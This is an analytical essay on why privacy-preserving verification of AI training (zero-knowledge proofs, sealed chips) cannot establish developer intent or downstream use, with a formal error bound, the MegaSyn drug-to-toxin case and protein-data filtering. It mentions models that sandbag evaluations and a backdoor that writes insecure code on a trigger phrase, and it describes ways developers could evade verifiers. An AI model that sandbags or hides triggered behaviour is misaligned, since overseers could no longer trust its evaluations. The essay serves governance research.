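# Why privacy-preserving verification cannot establish what an AI model is for or how it will be used

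## What a proof about an AI model can cover

Privacy-preserving verification techniques would let an AI developer prove facts about a model or its training without showing the model to anyone. Some of these techniques are purely mathematical, and others depend on special features of computer chips. Governments and researchers want them because enforcing AI rules, or any future AI treaty, requires a way to check compliance that companies and rival states can accept. The techniques can already prove a fair range of facts, though often only for small models, and the range will probably grow. But they seem likely to remain unable to prove developer intent, the purpose for which a developer builds or trains a model, or downstream use, what customers, governments or others do with the model or its outputs after release.

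### Models, provers and verifiers

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. The developer starts with arbitrary values, runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far its predictions were from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A leading developer repeats this step a vast number of times over several months, using thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model on an input to compute an output. It goes on for as long as anybody uses the model, sometimes on machines that the developer has never seen.

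The prover is the party that makes a claim about its training or inference, and the verifier is the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND, takes both terms from computer security. Its prover is a company or a government, and its verifier is a government body or some third party. Verification is narrower than investigation, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with training data. It uses "assessment" for trying to discover what data went into a model. Verification confirms or refutes a claim that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset, so somebody has to state that claim precisely before verification can begin.

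Commitments make such claims checkable. The developer runs a file, such as its training dataset, through a function that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string as the commitment. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but if the developer later changes a single word of the dataset, the string no longer matches.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed chips

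A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving the training of a common type of decision-tree model, gives the usual definition, which involves a public statement x, a secret w that only the prover holds, and a relation R that x and w must satisfy. The verifier learns only that a suitable w exists. In a proof of training, x contains commitments to a dataset and a model, w is the dataset and model themselves, and R holds when running the agreed training program on the dataset produces the model. In a sound system, an honest prover always succeeds and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

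Everything that a zero-knowledge proof establishes must have this form, and R must be something a computer can check. Within these limits, the guarantees are strong. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the method to language models, states that a cheating developer cannot swap in weights other than the committed ones, change the declared architecture, or claim a test result that the committed weights do not achieve.

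Proofs about large models are slow to produce, at least for now. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the fastest existing system takes 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. No one can yet prove the full training run of a leading model, but the three researchers think a working proof of concept is about three years away.

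Sealed hardware is further along in development. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a chip, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. The chip can sign a report, called an attestation, of which software it loaded into that area. A verifier who has inspected the software and trusts the chip then knows what was done to data the verifier never saw. Chipmakers sell this feature as confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes an evaluation in which the developer brings a private model, the evaluator brings private test questions, both review the code beforehand, and each learns only the final result.

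*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated an exchange of this sort. The evaluator also has secrets to protect, because a test of what a model can explain about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass the test.

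A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics that anyone can examine, whereas an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it. Harack would not trust today's confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, but he considers it good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models.

### Structured transparency

These tools apply a more general idea, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) named structured transparency. It means designing an information flow so that a party learns the answer it needs and nothing more. Older practices share this aim. A secret ballot gives the public the true count but hides who voted for whom, and a bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without seeing what its owner packed.

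A driver's licence is a poorly designed proof of age. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a barman who needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink. He has to look at the whole card, which also shows the customer's height, eye colour, name and address. The customer cannot cut out the date of birth and hand that over, because the barman could not tell whose it was. Bluemke and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Cryptography solves it by letting a digital licence prove that its holder is above the legal age without revealing even the date of birth.

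An AI developer might today have to open its records and expose the model's weights, training methods and data to show a regulator one fact about a training run, such as that it used less than a certain amount of computing power. The developer has commercial reasons to refuse, and a state whose laboratories work on military problems has stronger ones. The usual alternative is to take the developer's word. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations for the general-purpose models it treats as a systemic risk, and that enforcement relies on what developers report about themselves. Self-reporting is even less adequate between states, because a government that holds back while its rival cheats ends up worse off. Baker and colleagues treat this as the main reason for verification.

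An inspector with full access to every leading AI laboratory would hold more secrets than any of them, and if the records included conversations with chatbots, the secrets of many ordinary people too. Bluemke and colleagues call this danger the recursive oversight problem, or "who watches the watchers". Structured transparency addresses this by letting the overseer see only the result of an agreed test. That is its main attraction for people who want firm control over AI developers but also fear the concentration of information in a government's hands.

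Once people have a piece of information, they can copy it and use it as they please, and only law or social pressure stands in the way. Trask and colleagues write that this copy problem "can never truly be solved", although good tools can reduce the harm. The barman has a related problem, because even with a perfect proof of age, he does not know whether the customer plans to drive home.

### Four kinds of claim

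People who discuss verification often talk about checking "what a developer is doing" with AI. That phrase conflates claims about a computation, a model's capabilities, the developer's intent and downstream use.

Claims about a computation concern what the machines did, such as which data went in, which program ran and how many operations it took. The techniques above are best suited to these claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing zero-knowledge systems by what they certify. Some prove that a committed model produced a given output, and others that each step of a training run followed the declared procedure. Others prove a property of the training, such as that the developer added the random noise that protects the individuals in a dataset. Hardware could certify a similar range. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes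 signed certificates for the amount of computing, the type of workload (such as training or deployment), and details such as whether a dataset contains high-risk material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is the most optimistic. It describes re-running parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and says this should verify "practically all properties of a training run".

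Claims about capability concern what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. They are harder to prove, but the same tools work because a test is also a computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then choose a function and request its result. If the function is a chemistry exam, the proof shows that the committed model got the reported score. It does not show whether the exam measures the danger that people worry about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability, among the open problems of evaluation. Better exams would help, since the weakness is in the exam and not in the proof.

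Developer intent poses a different problem because it is unclear what the verifier should compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closest in the technical literature, suggesting that a verifier might one day confirm that a developer trained a model to follow a particular "constitution", a set of written principles for the model's behaviour. How to do this privately is still an open problem. Even a complete solution would cover only the goals that training gave the model. A company can train a model to be polite, honest and law-abiding and still want it for a purpose that isn't in the constitution.

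Rule-makers can respond by regulating something measurable instead of purpose. Baker and colleagues translate a range of policy goals into rules about measurable properties of models, data or code, and their methods apply to any rule that can be expressed this way. For example, a limit on models "specialized for military purposes" becomes a limit on training with weapons data. This is a proxy rule, a rule about something measurable that stands in for a rule about purpose. Such a rule may be sensible, but a verifier who finds no weapons data has confirmed only that fact. Baker and colleagues warn that it takes separate analysis to tell whether technical rules serve the policy behind them. They add that small models, which their methods may miss, are often enough for narrow military applications.

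Downstream use is the most contested of the four, because several serious authors list it among the things that verification could cover. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes "application-specific verification", a check on whether an industry such as healthcare, finance or the military is using a system, but its brief gives no method for doing this. Harack writes that a state could show that its civilian computers are doing civilian work. His method relies on commitments that the hardware produces while it computes, which a neutral data centre later checks against the full records. To separate civilian from military work, those checks would have to examine what the machines were processing, and do so continually.

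Baker and colleagues' proposal can cover some rules on deployment because it counts users' prompts and the model's replies as "data". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists checking for "non-blacklisted uses" among its goals, and proposes tapping the network inside a data centre to capture evidence that can identify every pass through the model. Neither approach works once the model has left the data centre. Bluemke and colleagues note that a laboratory that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot verify how people use them. Harack and colleagues similarly expect the risk of downstream misuse to remain the crucial limit on agreements between states to share AI chips or knowledge, even with better privacy-preserving tools.

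The case for a lasting limit on verification has two steps. First, developer intent and downstream use are not properties of the computation that produced the model, so even a complete proof about that computation does not contain them. Second, other people use the model after it is built, often for years, so anyone who wants to check how it is used must keep observing them. The second step is more open to dispute, because observation does not require a person to read the messages. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that the owner of a therapy app could check its model's replies against quality guidelines without learning anything about a particular patient. This kind of privacy changes who sees the conversations, but the check still has to run on them.

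### Two laboratories, one model

Suppose two laboratories each train a model using the same dataset, architecture, program and starting weights. They also configure their chips so that a repeated run gives exactly the same result, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The two resulting files of weights are identical.

The first laboratory sells coding help to software companies. Typically, a programmer pastes in a function that crashes and the model returns a version that works. The second laboratory's only customer is an interior ministry that collects the private messages of a whole population. The ministry uses the model to check each message for signs that the writer is a dissenter, and officials receive a list of names. Neither laboratory had to alter the model for its purpose, because a general-purpose language model that can interpret code can also interpret personal messages.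 Both laboratories had their purpose in mind from the start of training. Each now publishes its commitments and offers a verifier a full zero-knowledge proof of its training run.

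## A zero-knowledge proof of a training run

No developer can yet produce the proof that the two laboratories offer. The most detailed plan, proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues in June 2026, describes how a developer could produce one for the main training run of a leading model while keeping its data, weights and architecture secret. If the plan works, a verifier will learn a great deal about both laboratories but will still be unable to tell which one sells coding help and which one supplies the ministry.

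### Earlier attempts

Researchers began with much smaller models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarises a 2023 project in which Policharla and six colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on 4 gigabytes of data. The proof added roughly 4,000 times the computation needed for the training.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) judged cryptographic proofs too slow for large models and designed a check that needs less computation but gives up privacy. The developer gives the verifier its training data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier repeats only a few segments of the run and uses quicker tests on the rest, because a government that routinely repeated whole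 runs would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

One of these tests relies on memorisation. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier can take a small sample of the data that the developer claims to have used before a checkpoint and test whether the checkpoint predicts it unusually well. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random number computed from the dataset. This makes it very hard to invent a training history for a finished model.

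In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the tests caught simulated developers who spliced two training runs together or made up checkpoints. The new tests required about 1.3% as much computing as the training. But a developer who added a modest amount of undeclared data in a few places could still go undetected. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data from those attempts does not exist before training starts.

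### How the 2026 proposal works

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the idea of checking a run in a few random places, but their verifier never sees the secrets.

Before training, the developer writes a specification of everything in one training step, including the model's layers, the rule for adjusting the weights, the order of the data and how the chips round numbers. It then publishes a commitment to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The commitment uses a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of many small pieces into one fingerprint of the whole. The developer can later prove something about a single piece, such as one training document, and show that it belongs to the committed dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that earlier proofs of training did not hide the training procedure, because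 the public proof or checking program contained it. In the new design, the verifier sees only the specification's fingerprint.

By itself, this commitment is, in the proposal's words, "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". The "intent" is the procedure the developer plans to run, not what the model is for. To tie the plan to real machines, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the committed starting weights and proves that the result follows from the specification.

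The full run then begins. A leading model is too large for one machine, so many machines share the work and exchange results at every step. The verifier places taps on the network between them, and each tap takes fingerprints of the traffic. Without the taps, all the evidence would come from the developer, who could produce consistent records of a training run that never happened while the chips did something else. In the stronger version of the design, the verifier owns the taps. In the weaker version, the developer's network cards take the fingerprints and sign attestations of their software.

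The chips also fingerprint six arrays of intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. The developer publishes the fingerprints as a chain in which each entry depends on the one before it. The developer cannot later change an entry without breaking the chain from that point on.

The verifier then issues random challenges. Before training, it chose a secret random number and published a commitment to it. Once training is over and the chain is fixed, it reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check. If the developer knew these in advance, it could cheat everywhere else. The commitment prevents the verifier from changing its selection after seeing the record.

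For each challenged step, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and passes the results to a public program that checks them without redoing all the work. To check the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, for example, the program picks one value in the result and takes the row and column that produced it. It confirms that they match the published fingerprints and recalculates the value. If at least 1% of the values in the result are wrong, a check of 4,605 random values has only about a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of missing every error.

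The checking program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that executes a program on hidden inputs and produces a proof of the outcome. The proof is about 200 kilobytes.

This requires the repeated step to match the original exactly. But chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the developer has to force the chips to use a fixed order. Many earlier zero-knowledge systems converted the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips had performed. The new design builds the chips' rounding rules into the proof.

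### Estimated costs and missing pieces

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-weight model Meta released in 2024. On a budget of 100 million dollars, that is 2 to 10 million. Baker and colleagues had earlier reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times for zero-knowledge proofs of training. Most of the difference comes from checking small random samples instead of proving every operation.

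Nobody has measured the total at this scale. The three researchers measured only how much training slows when operations are forced into a fixed order, using a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. The slowdown was 1.6% with short texts and 8.2% with the longest they tried. They applied these figures to the larger model and added estimates for the rest.

Their estimate of about three years for a proof of concept is shorter than the six to ten years for specially designed verification chips, but it depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to adjust each weight. *zkLLMPoT* says that an existing system, Kaizen, can prove the training of an image-recognition model at about 15 minutes per step. But it also says that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually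 use, and that the protocol needs a redesign if this turns out to be impossible.

Other specialists are cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April feasibility review, cites an earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient at this scale. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats them as a tentative "plan B", behind re-running samples of the work on isolated machines. One of the proposal's three researchers has applied for a grant to continue the research. In the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the researcher says the most likely failure is finding only robust protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that attackers can defeat.

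The design also leaves out much of current practice, including mixture-of-experts models (in which each word passes through only a few parts of the network, chosen as the model runs), reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and traffic between chips inside one machine. Since the proposal describes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important at the frontier, a first working version might not apply to the models that governments worry about most. The proposal treats all of these as extensions that can be added later, and it starts with ordinary pre-training because every later version of a model is built from the pre-trained one.

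Sampling can also miss small-scale cheating. If a developer departs from the specification in 1% of its steps, a verifier who checks 1,000 random steps will miss this about 4 times in 100,000. But if the developer alters a single step in a run of 100,000, the same verifier has only a 1% chance of catching it. Proving 1,000 complete steps would also be expensive, at about $14 million by the proposal's prices. Its suggested audit plan costs $326,000 because it proves ten complete steps and relies on thousands of smaller checks for the rest.

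These difficulties do not affect the argument about purpose, so the discussion from here on assumes that engineers have solved every open problem and that the verifier can check every step of every kind of training.

### What such a proof can state

The proposal lets a developer commit to certain claims at the start and then prove throughout the run that they remain true. These claims fall into three groups.

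Claims about compute cover the number of operations, the amount of text processed and the hours of chip time. A counter adds the operations in each step to the running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the declared limit. These are the cheapest claims to check, because a larger model, extra data or extra steps are easy to detect. For example, if a developer trains on ten times as much data as it declared, only one batch in ten will match the committed dataset, so checking two random batches will expose the discrepancy 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think enforcing a compute limit alone would cost only 15,000 to 25,000 dollars per run.

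Claims about procedure describe what kind of training took place, or state that some phase, such as reinforcement learning, did not. A claim about data might be that a public classifier flagged less than a certain fraction of the dataset. The classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could look for private medical records or descriptions of weapons. If it fails to recognise some weapons data, the proof will be accurate about what the classifier flagged, but the result will be misleading.

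*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how similar rules could apply when a developer adapts an existing model. The developer proves that it used only permitted data and stayed within its quotas.

### Why purpose has no place in the relation

All these claims have the form introduced earlier, that for a public statement x there exists a hidden w such that the relation R(x, w) holds. In the 2026 proposal, x contains the commitments, the declared length of the run, the fingerprints from the chips and taps, and the verifier's random choices. The hidden w contains the specification, the dataset, the weights after every step, the intermediate results and the raw network traffic. R holds if all of these are consistent, which requires that each batch come from the committed data in the declared order, each new set of weights follow from the previous one, and the traffic match the taps' fingerprints.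 Neither x nor w includes a reason for training the model, and R does not depend on one.

A regulator could add a field called "purpose" to the specification, alongside the fields for the layers, the data order and the rounding rules. Both laboratories would write "coding help" in it. R could then check that the field contains those words, and a valid proof would show that each laboratory had committed to them. The proof would not show that the words were true, because their truth does not depend on anything else in the training record.

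The relation could also cover documents from outside the training run. A developer might prove that it holds a signed contract with a software company, without revealing the company's name. That would be evidence about its plans, but the proof establishes only that such a document exists. The laboratory that supplies the ministry could sign a small contract with a software company and prove the same thing. To rule out a contract with the ministry, the verifier would need a list of all the laboratory's contracts, and the mathematics cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

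### A limit on any test of purpose

Perhaps a cleverer test could detect purpose indirectly, from some subtle pattern in the training run. A short derivation shows when this is impossible.

Suppose a verifier wants to pass developers with an acceptable purpose and fail developers with a harmful one. Its test uses the record of the training run, which means everything the verifier can observe about the computation. Two numbers describe how often the test goes wrong:

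- δ (delta) is the error rate for acceptable purposes. A developer with an acceptable purpose passes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- ε (epsilon) is the error rate for harmful purposes. A developer with a harmful purpose passes with probability at most ε.

A useful test keeps both error rates small. Choi and colleagues set a similar standard for checking claims about training data. Their verifier must almost always accept a truthful developer and reject a false dataset, with both error rates far below one half.

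Now suppose that developers of both kinds run the same computation. Their records then look the same, or if chance plays a part, every possible record is equally likely from either kind. The test sees only the record, so it must pass both kinds equally often. Call this shared pass rate p. The definition of δ requires p ≥ 1 − δ, and the definition of ε requires p ≤ ε. Both can hold only if 1 − δ ≤ ε, and therefore

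**δ + ε ≥ 1**

A test that passes everybody has δ = 0 and ε = 1, one that fails everybody has δ = 1 and ε = 0, and a coin toss has δ = ε = 1/2. In each case δ + ε = 1. No test of purpose can have a lower total, so none can meet the standard that Choi and colleagues set for training data.

Two real training runs will rarely be exactly alike. Total variation distance, written τ (tau), measures how far apart the two kinds of record are. For any set of possible records, one can ask how likely each kind of developer is to produce a record in that set, and τ is the largest difference between the two probabilities. It equals 0 when the records are equally likely from both kinds of developer, and 1 when a record always gives its developer away. The records that pass a test form one such set, so the two pass rates can differ by at most τ. This means that (1 − δ) − ε ≤ τ, or

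**δ + ε ≥ 1 − τ**

If τ is 0.05, for example, a test that passes 95% of developers with an acceptable purpose must also pass at least 90% of those with a harmful one. Making the test random does not help, since a coin toss carries no information about purpose. Watching several independent runs can help, because the distance can grow to as much as n times τ over n runs. But if τ is 0, the distance stays at 0 however many runs the verifier watches.

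The two laboratories used the same program, data and starting weights, so their computations do not differ and τ is 0. Sound zero-knowledge systems would pass both almost every time, because the laboratory that supplies the ministry has told the truth about its training run. For these systems, δ is close to 0 and ε is close to 1.

Giving up privacy would not change the result. The derivation doesn't limit what the record contains or how much computing power the verifier has, so it also applies to an inspector who copies every weight and reads the whole dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs make the verifier's position slightly worse, because two developers with different datasets can look alike to the verifier if both datasets satisfy R.

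The argument depends on the same computation serving both the harmful and the acceptable purpose. This is true for the two laboratories, but not if the harmful purpose requires different data or a different training goal, as can happen with models that design drugs. Then τ is greater than 0, and a good test may exist.

But a developer with a harmful purpose can often make τ smaller. If the laboratory that supplies the ministry knows that verifiers look for private messages in training data, it can leave those messages out and accept a slightly worse model. It could also train a general model under full inspection and later adapt it on a few unmonitored machines. A rule about training data can therefore make a harmful project more expensive or less effective. The size of this effect depends on how well an ordinary model already does the job.

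The derivation also does not cover evidence from outside the computation. An investigator who found the ministry's contract, or an email about the list of dissenters, would know which laboratory was which.

### Absent and hidden properties

This limit is different from the general difficulty of understanding AI models. Some properties of a computation are present but hard to find. For example, a developer who adds the kind of undeclared data that Choi and colleagues could not detect has performed a different computation from the one it reported. A model may also have a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. That behaviour is a fact about the model's weights even if no current method can find it.

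For hidden properties, a verifier with full access sees records that differ. If the difference always appears somewhere in the weights or the data, τ is 1 and the formula reduces to δ + ε ≥ 0, which does not rule out a perfect test, although finding one may take decades or prove impractical. Better tools for examining models could make steady progress on such problems. They could not reveal the two laboratories' purposes, because the weights are identical in both cases.

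A model's abilities can suggest what somebody wanted from it, which may be why people sometimes describe a model as if its purpose were inside it. A model that is excellent at finding faults in software, for example, was probably trained to find them. This kind of inference can be reasonable, but it relies on knowing what developers usually want, and it fails when people with different aims want the same ability. A company that repairs software faults and a criminal group that exploits them would both want that model.

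### Training towards a published specification

A developer might object that it can prove something much closer to intent. It could publish a behaviour specification, like the "constitution" mentioned earlier, with a rule that the model must not help to identify political dissenters. It could then prove that it used reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the specification. The developer would argue that this is good evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

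Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list such a proof as an open problem and outline how it might work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a score for how good the model's answer was. Sometimes a simple rule can calculate the score, for example by testing whether code runs correctly, and the developer can include that rule in its committed specification. If another model assigns the scores, that model needs its own commitment and proof of training. The random choices behind each answer also have to be reproducible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding, where a rule can be used to check whether an answer is right.

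A reward for respecting dissenters would be harder to check. The proof would show that the developer used a particular scoring model, but people would still have to judge whether its scores reflected the published rule. If the scores do reflect the rule and the training works, the model will refuse to pick out dissenters. That would help, because the ministry would have to remove the refusal or look for another model.

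Even then, the proof shows what the developer did but not why. One company might train towards the specification because its staff care about political freedom, and another because it wants regulators to approve the model before it sells a modified copy to the ministry. Both would run the same training and produce the same proof. The ministry might not even need a modified copy. It could ask the model to list every complaint about public services in a batch of messages, as a city council might for good reasons, and then have its officials match the complaints to names.

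## When purpose leaves a trace: a drug-discovery model and the EU AI Act

Unlike the two laboratories, someone who wants a poison and someone who wants a medicine may have to run different programs. If so, τ is above 0, and there is a difference that a verifier could detect. Drug discovery is an unusually clean example because the same researchers ran one system for both purposes.

### A reversed scoring rule

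Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that uses software to look for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, decided to test this on their system, MegaSyn. They published the result with two co-authors in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

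MegaSyn proposes new molecules and uses predictive models, trained on public data, to estimate each one's effects in the body. It combines these estimates into a score and searches for molecules that score well. Normally a molecule gains points for useful activity and loses them for toxicity. For the test, the researchers changed the scoring so that toxicity also added points. In less than six hours the system produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

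The machine was a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina told the magazine that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could manufacture them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly failed at things that seemed possible in theory. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, reasonably holds that the test showed how easily a medical system can be redirected, but not that the resulting molecules would work as weapons. The question of purpose concerns only the redirection, so it doesn't depend on whether the molecules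 would work.

The toxicity predictor served both purposes. The company built it to steer away from harmful molecules, but improving it for that purpose also makes it better at steering towards them. A complete proof of the predictor's training would therefore be the same for either purpose. The two purposes can even share a biological target. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target as a well-known nerve agent, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease.

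The difference was in the objective, the rule that defines a good result. An objective is part of a program, so a developer can commit to it and prove that a run followed it. If a regulator had required every molecule generator to penalise toxicity, such a proof would have exposed the change. The requirement would also fit current practice, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a recent review, reports that designers now build toxicity penalties into their objectives from the start. But the proof would have to cover the search for molecules as well as the training of the predictor, because the purpose became visible in the search.

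### Toxic objectives with harmless purposes

An objective that rewards toxicity may be meant for finding a drug rather than a weapon, because many cancer drugs work by killing cells. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* describes a system that searches for molecules that kill one type of cell and spare another. In three of their seven design exercises, the researchers reversed the medical aim and tried to kill a non-cancerous type of cell while sparing cancer cells. They describe this as a purely academic exercise. A verifier who saw only those three objectives could easily draw the wrong conclusion about their purpose.

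In the MegaSyn test, Urbina and Ekins wanted to warn people, but a poisoner who used the same system in the same way would have left the same record. A verifier who failed every developer with that objective would also have failed Urbina and Ekins, correctly identifying the objective but mistaking their purpose.

That might still be a good rule. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins asks whether the test should have happened at all. He says the journal's editor and reviewers cut details from the paper even after its authors had censored it. A regulator could reasonably decide that nobody should run such a search without permission. Because this proxy rule would not depend on the researchers' reasons, the regulator could use a proof to enforce it for any run the verifier knows about.

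### What training data can show

Training data can also suggest a model's purpose, but the MegaSyn test shows the risk of relying on it. To the researchers' surprise, the system produced nerve agents that were not in its training data. A zero-knowledge proof that the dataset contained no chemical weapons would have been correct but falsely reassuring. *BatGPT-Chem*, which presents a language model for chemistry, describes an attempt to filter out hazardous data. The developers searched their training data for compounds on lists of hazardous substances and for words related to toxicity, addiction or explosives, and removed the 0.0002% of entries that matched. Even after such filtering, a model can sometimes infer a dangerous example from similar harmless ones.

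Biology offers better evidence that missing data can limit a model. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers hide parts of each sequence and train the model to fill them in. The model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful for designing vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Some developers therefore leave viruses out of the training data. The open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, which works with DNA, was trained without viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

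In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a full set of proteins and others on sets with viral proteins removed. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and the narrowest one they used for training removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

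The filtered models were worse at filling in viral proteins and almost unchanged on everything else. The gap widened as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations improved only 36% as much in models trained without viral proteins as in unfiltered ones, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. Maiwald and colleagues found that modest further training on the missing data restores the lost ability.

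A developer could commit to a filtered dataset and prove both that a public filter flagged nothing in it and that the released weights came from it. This would help a regulator, probably more than a proof about compute would. In *ViroBench*, a set of tests for models that work with viral genetic sequences, Dong (2026) found that training data diversity mattered more than model size. The biosecurity review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for authenticated records of where training data came from and for version control of datasets. It recommends these because attackers might tamper with the data, but the same records would support a proof about what the developer left out.

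Such a proof would describe one file of weights. It would not show that the model lacks every ability the filter was meant to remove, since the filter's effect varies so much between virus families. It also would not cover a copy that somebody trained further, or an unfiltered model that the developer kept for itself. It would not show why the developer used the filter.

The presence of viral data is ambiguous in a different way, because people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs need it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that biological data should remain open by default, with restrictions on a narrow set of new data that could give models dangerous abilities. It proposes sorting pathogen data into tiers by risk. If laboratories had to apply for data in the riskiest tiers, their applications would provide some evidence of purpose that the data itself cannot.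 That evidence would come from the institution that controls access. A proof of training could at most confirm that a laboratory used the data it requested.

### How the trace fades in general models

Purpose is easiest to see when it requires unusual data, a different training objective or a specialised model. A model that can only work with proteins was presumably built for some use involving proteins. It could help develop vaccines or weapons, but it couldn't be used for coding help or the surveillance of dissenters.

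Training a general language model leaves much less evidence of its purpose. Developers train these models on text about nearly everything, first to predict the next word and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. These objectives are the same whatever the developer plans to do with the model. MegaSyn's researchers had to write what they wanted into the program as a scoring rule, whereas the user of a general model states it in a prompt, after the training record is complete. A medical company and a criminal group could start from the same weights, and their uses might not differ until they type their first prompts.

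Further training that turns a general model into a specialised one may leave a clearer trace of the model's purpose. For example, an interior ministry's supplier might train its model on thousands of messages that officials have labelled as loyal or disloyal, which nobody would do to build a coding assistant. But the supplier could do this training on unmonitored machines, and it may not need the training as general models get better at following instructions.

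### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Courts and regulators often have to determine what somebody meant to do, and they rarely do so by examining a computation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, relies on documents. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the instructions, the promotional and sales material, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this definition did not change.

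Under this definition, purpose is what a company states in its documents, so a regulator can check it by reading them. It has the same weakness as the "purpose" field that a regulator might add to a training specification. Its one advantage over that field is that customers read the documents too. A company that wants to sell face-recognition software to a hundred police forces has to tell them what the software does, and it cannot easily tell the regulator something else. This pressure disappears when there is only one customer, as with the laboratory that supplies the ministry, because the supplier does not need to advertise.

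The Act does not rely entirely on the provider's stated purpose. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This lets the law hold a provider responsible for some uses it never advertised. The test becomes what a sensible person in the provider's position would have expected, rather than what the provider wanted.

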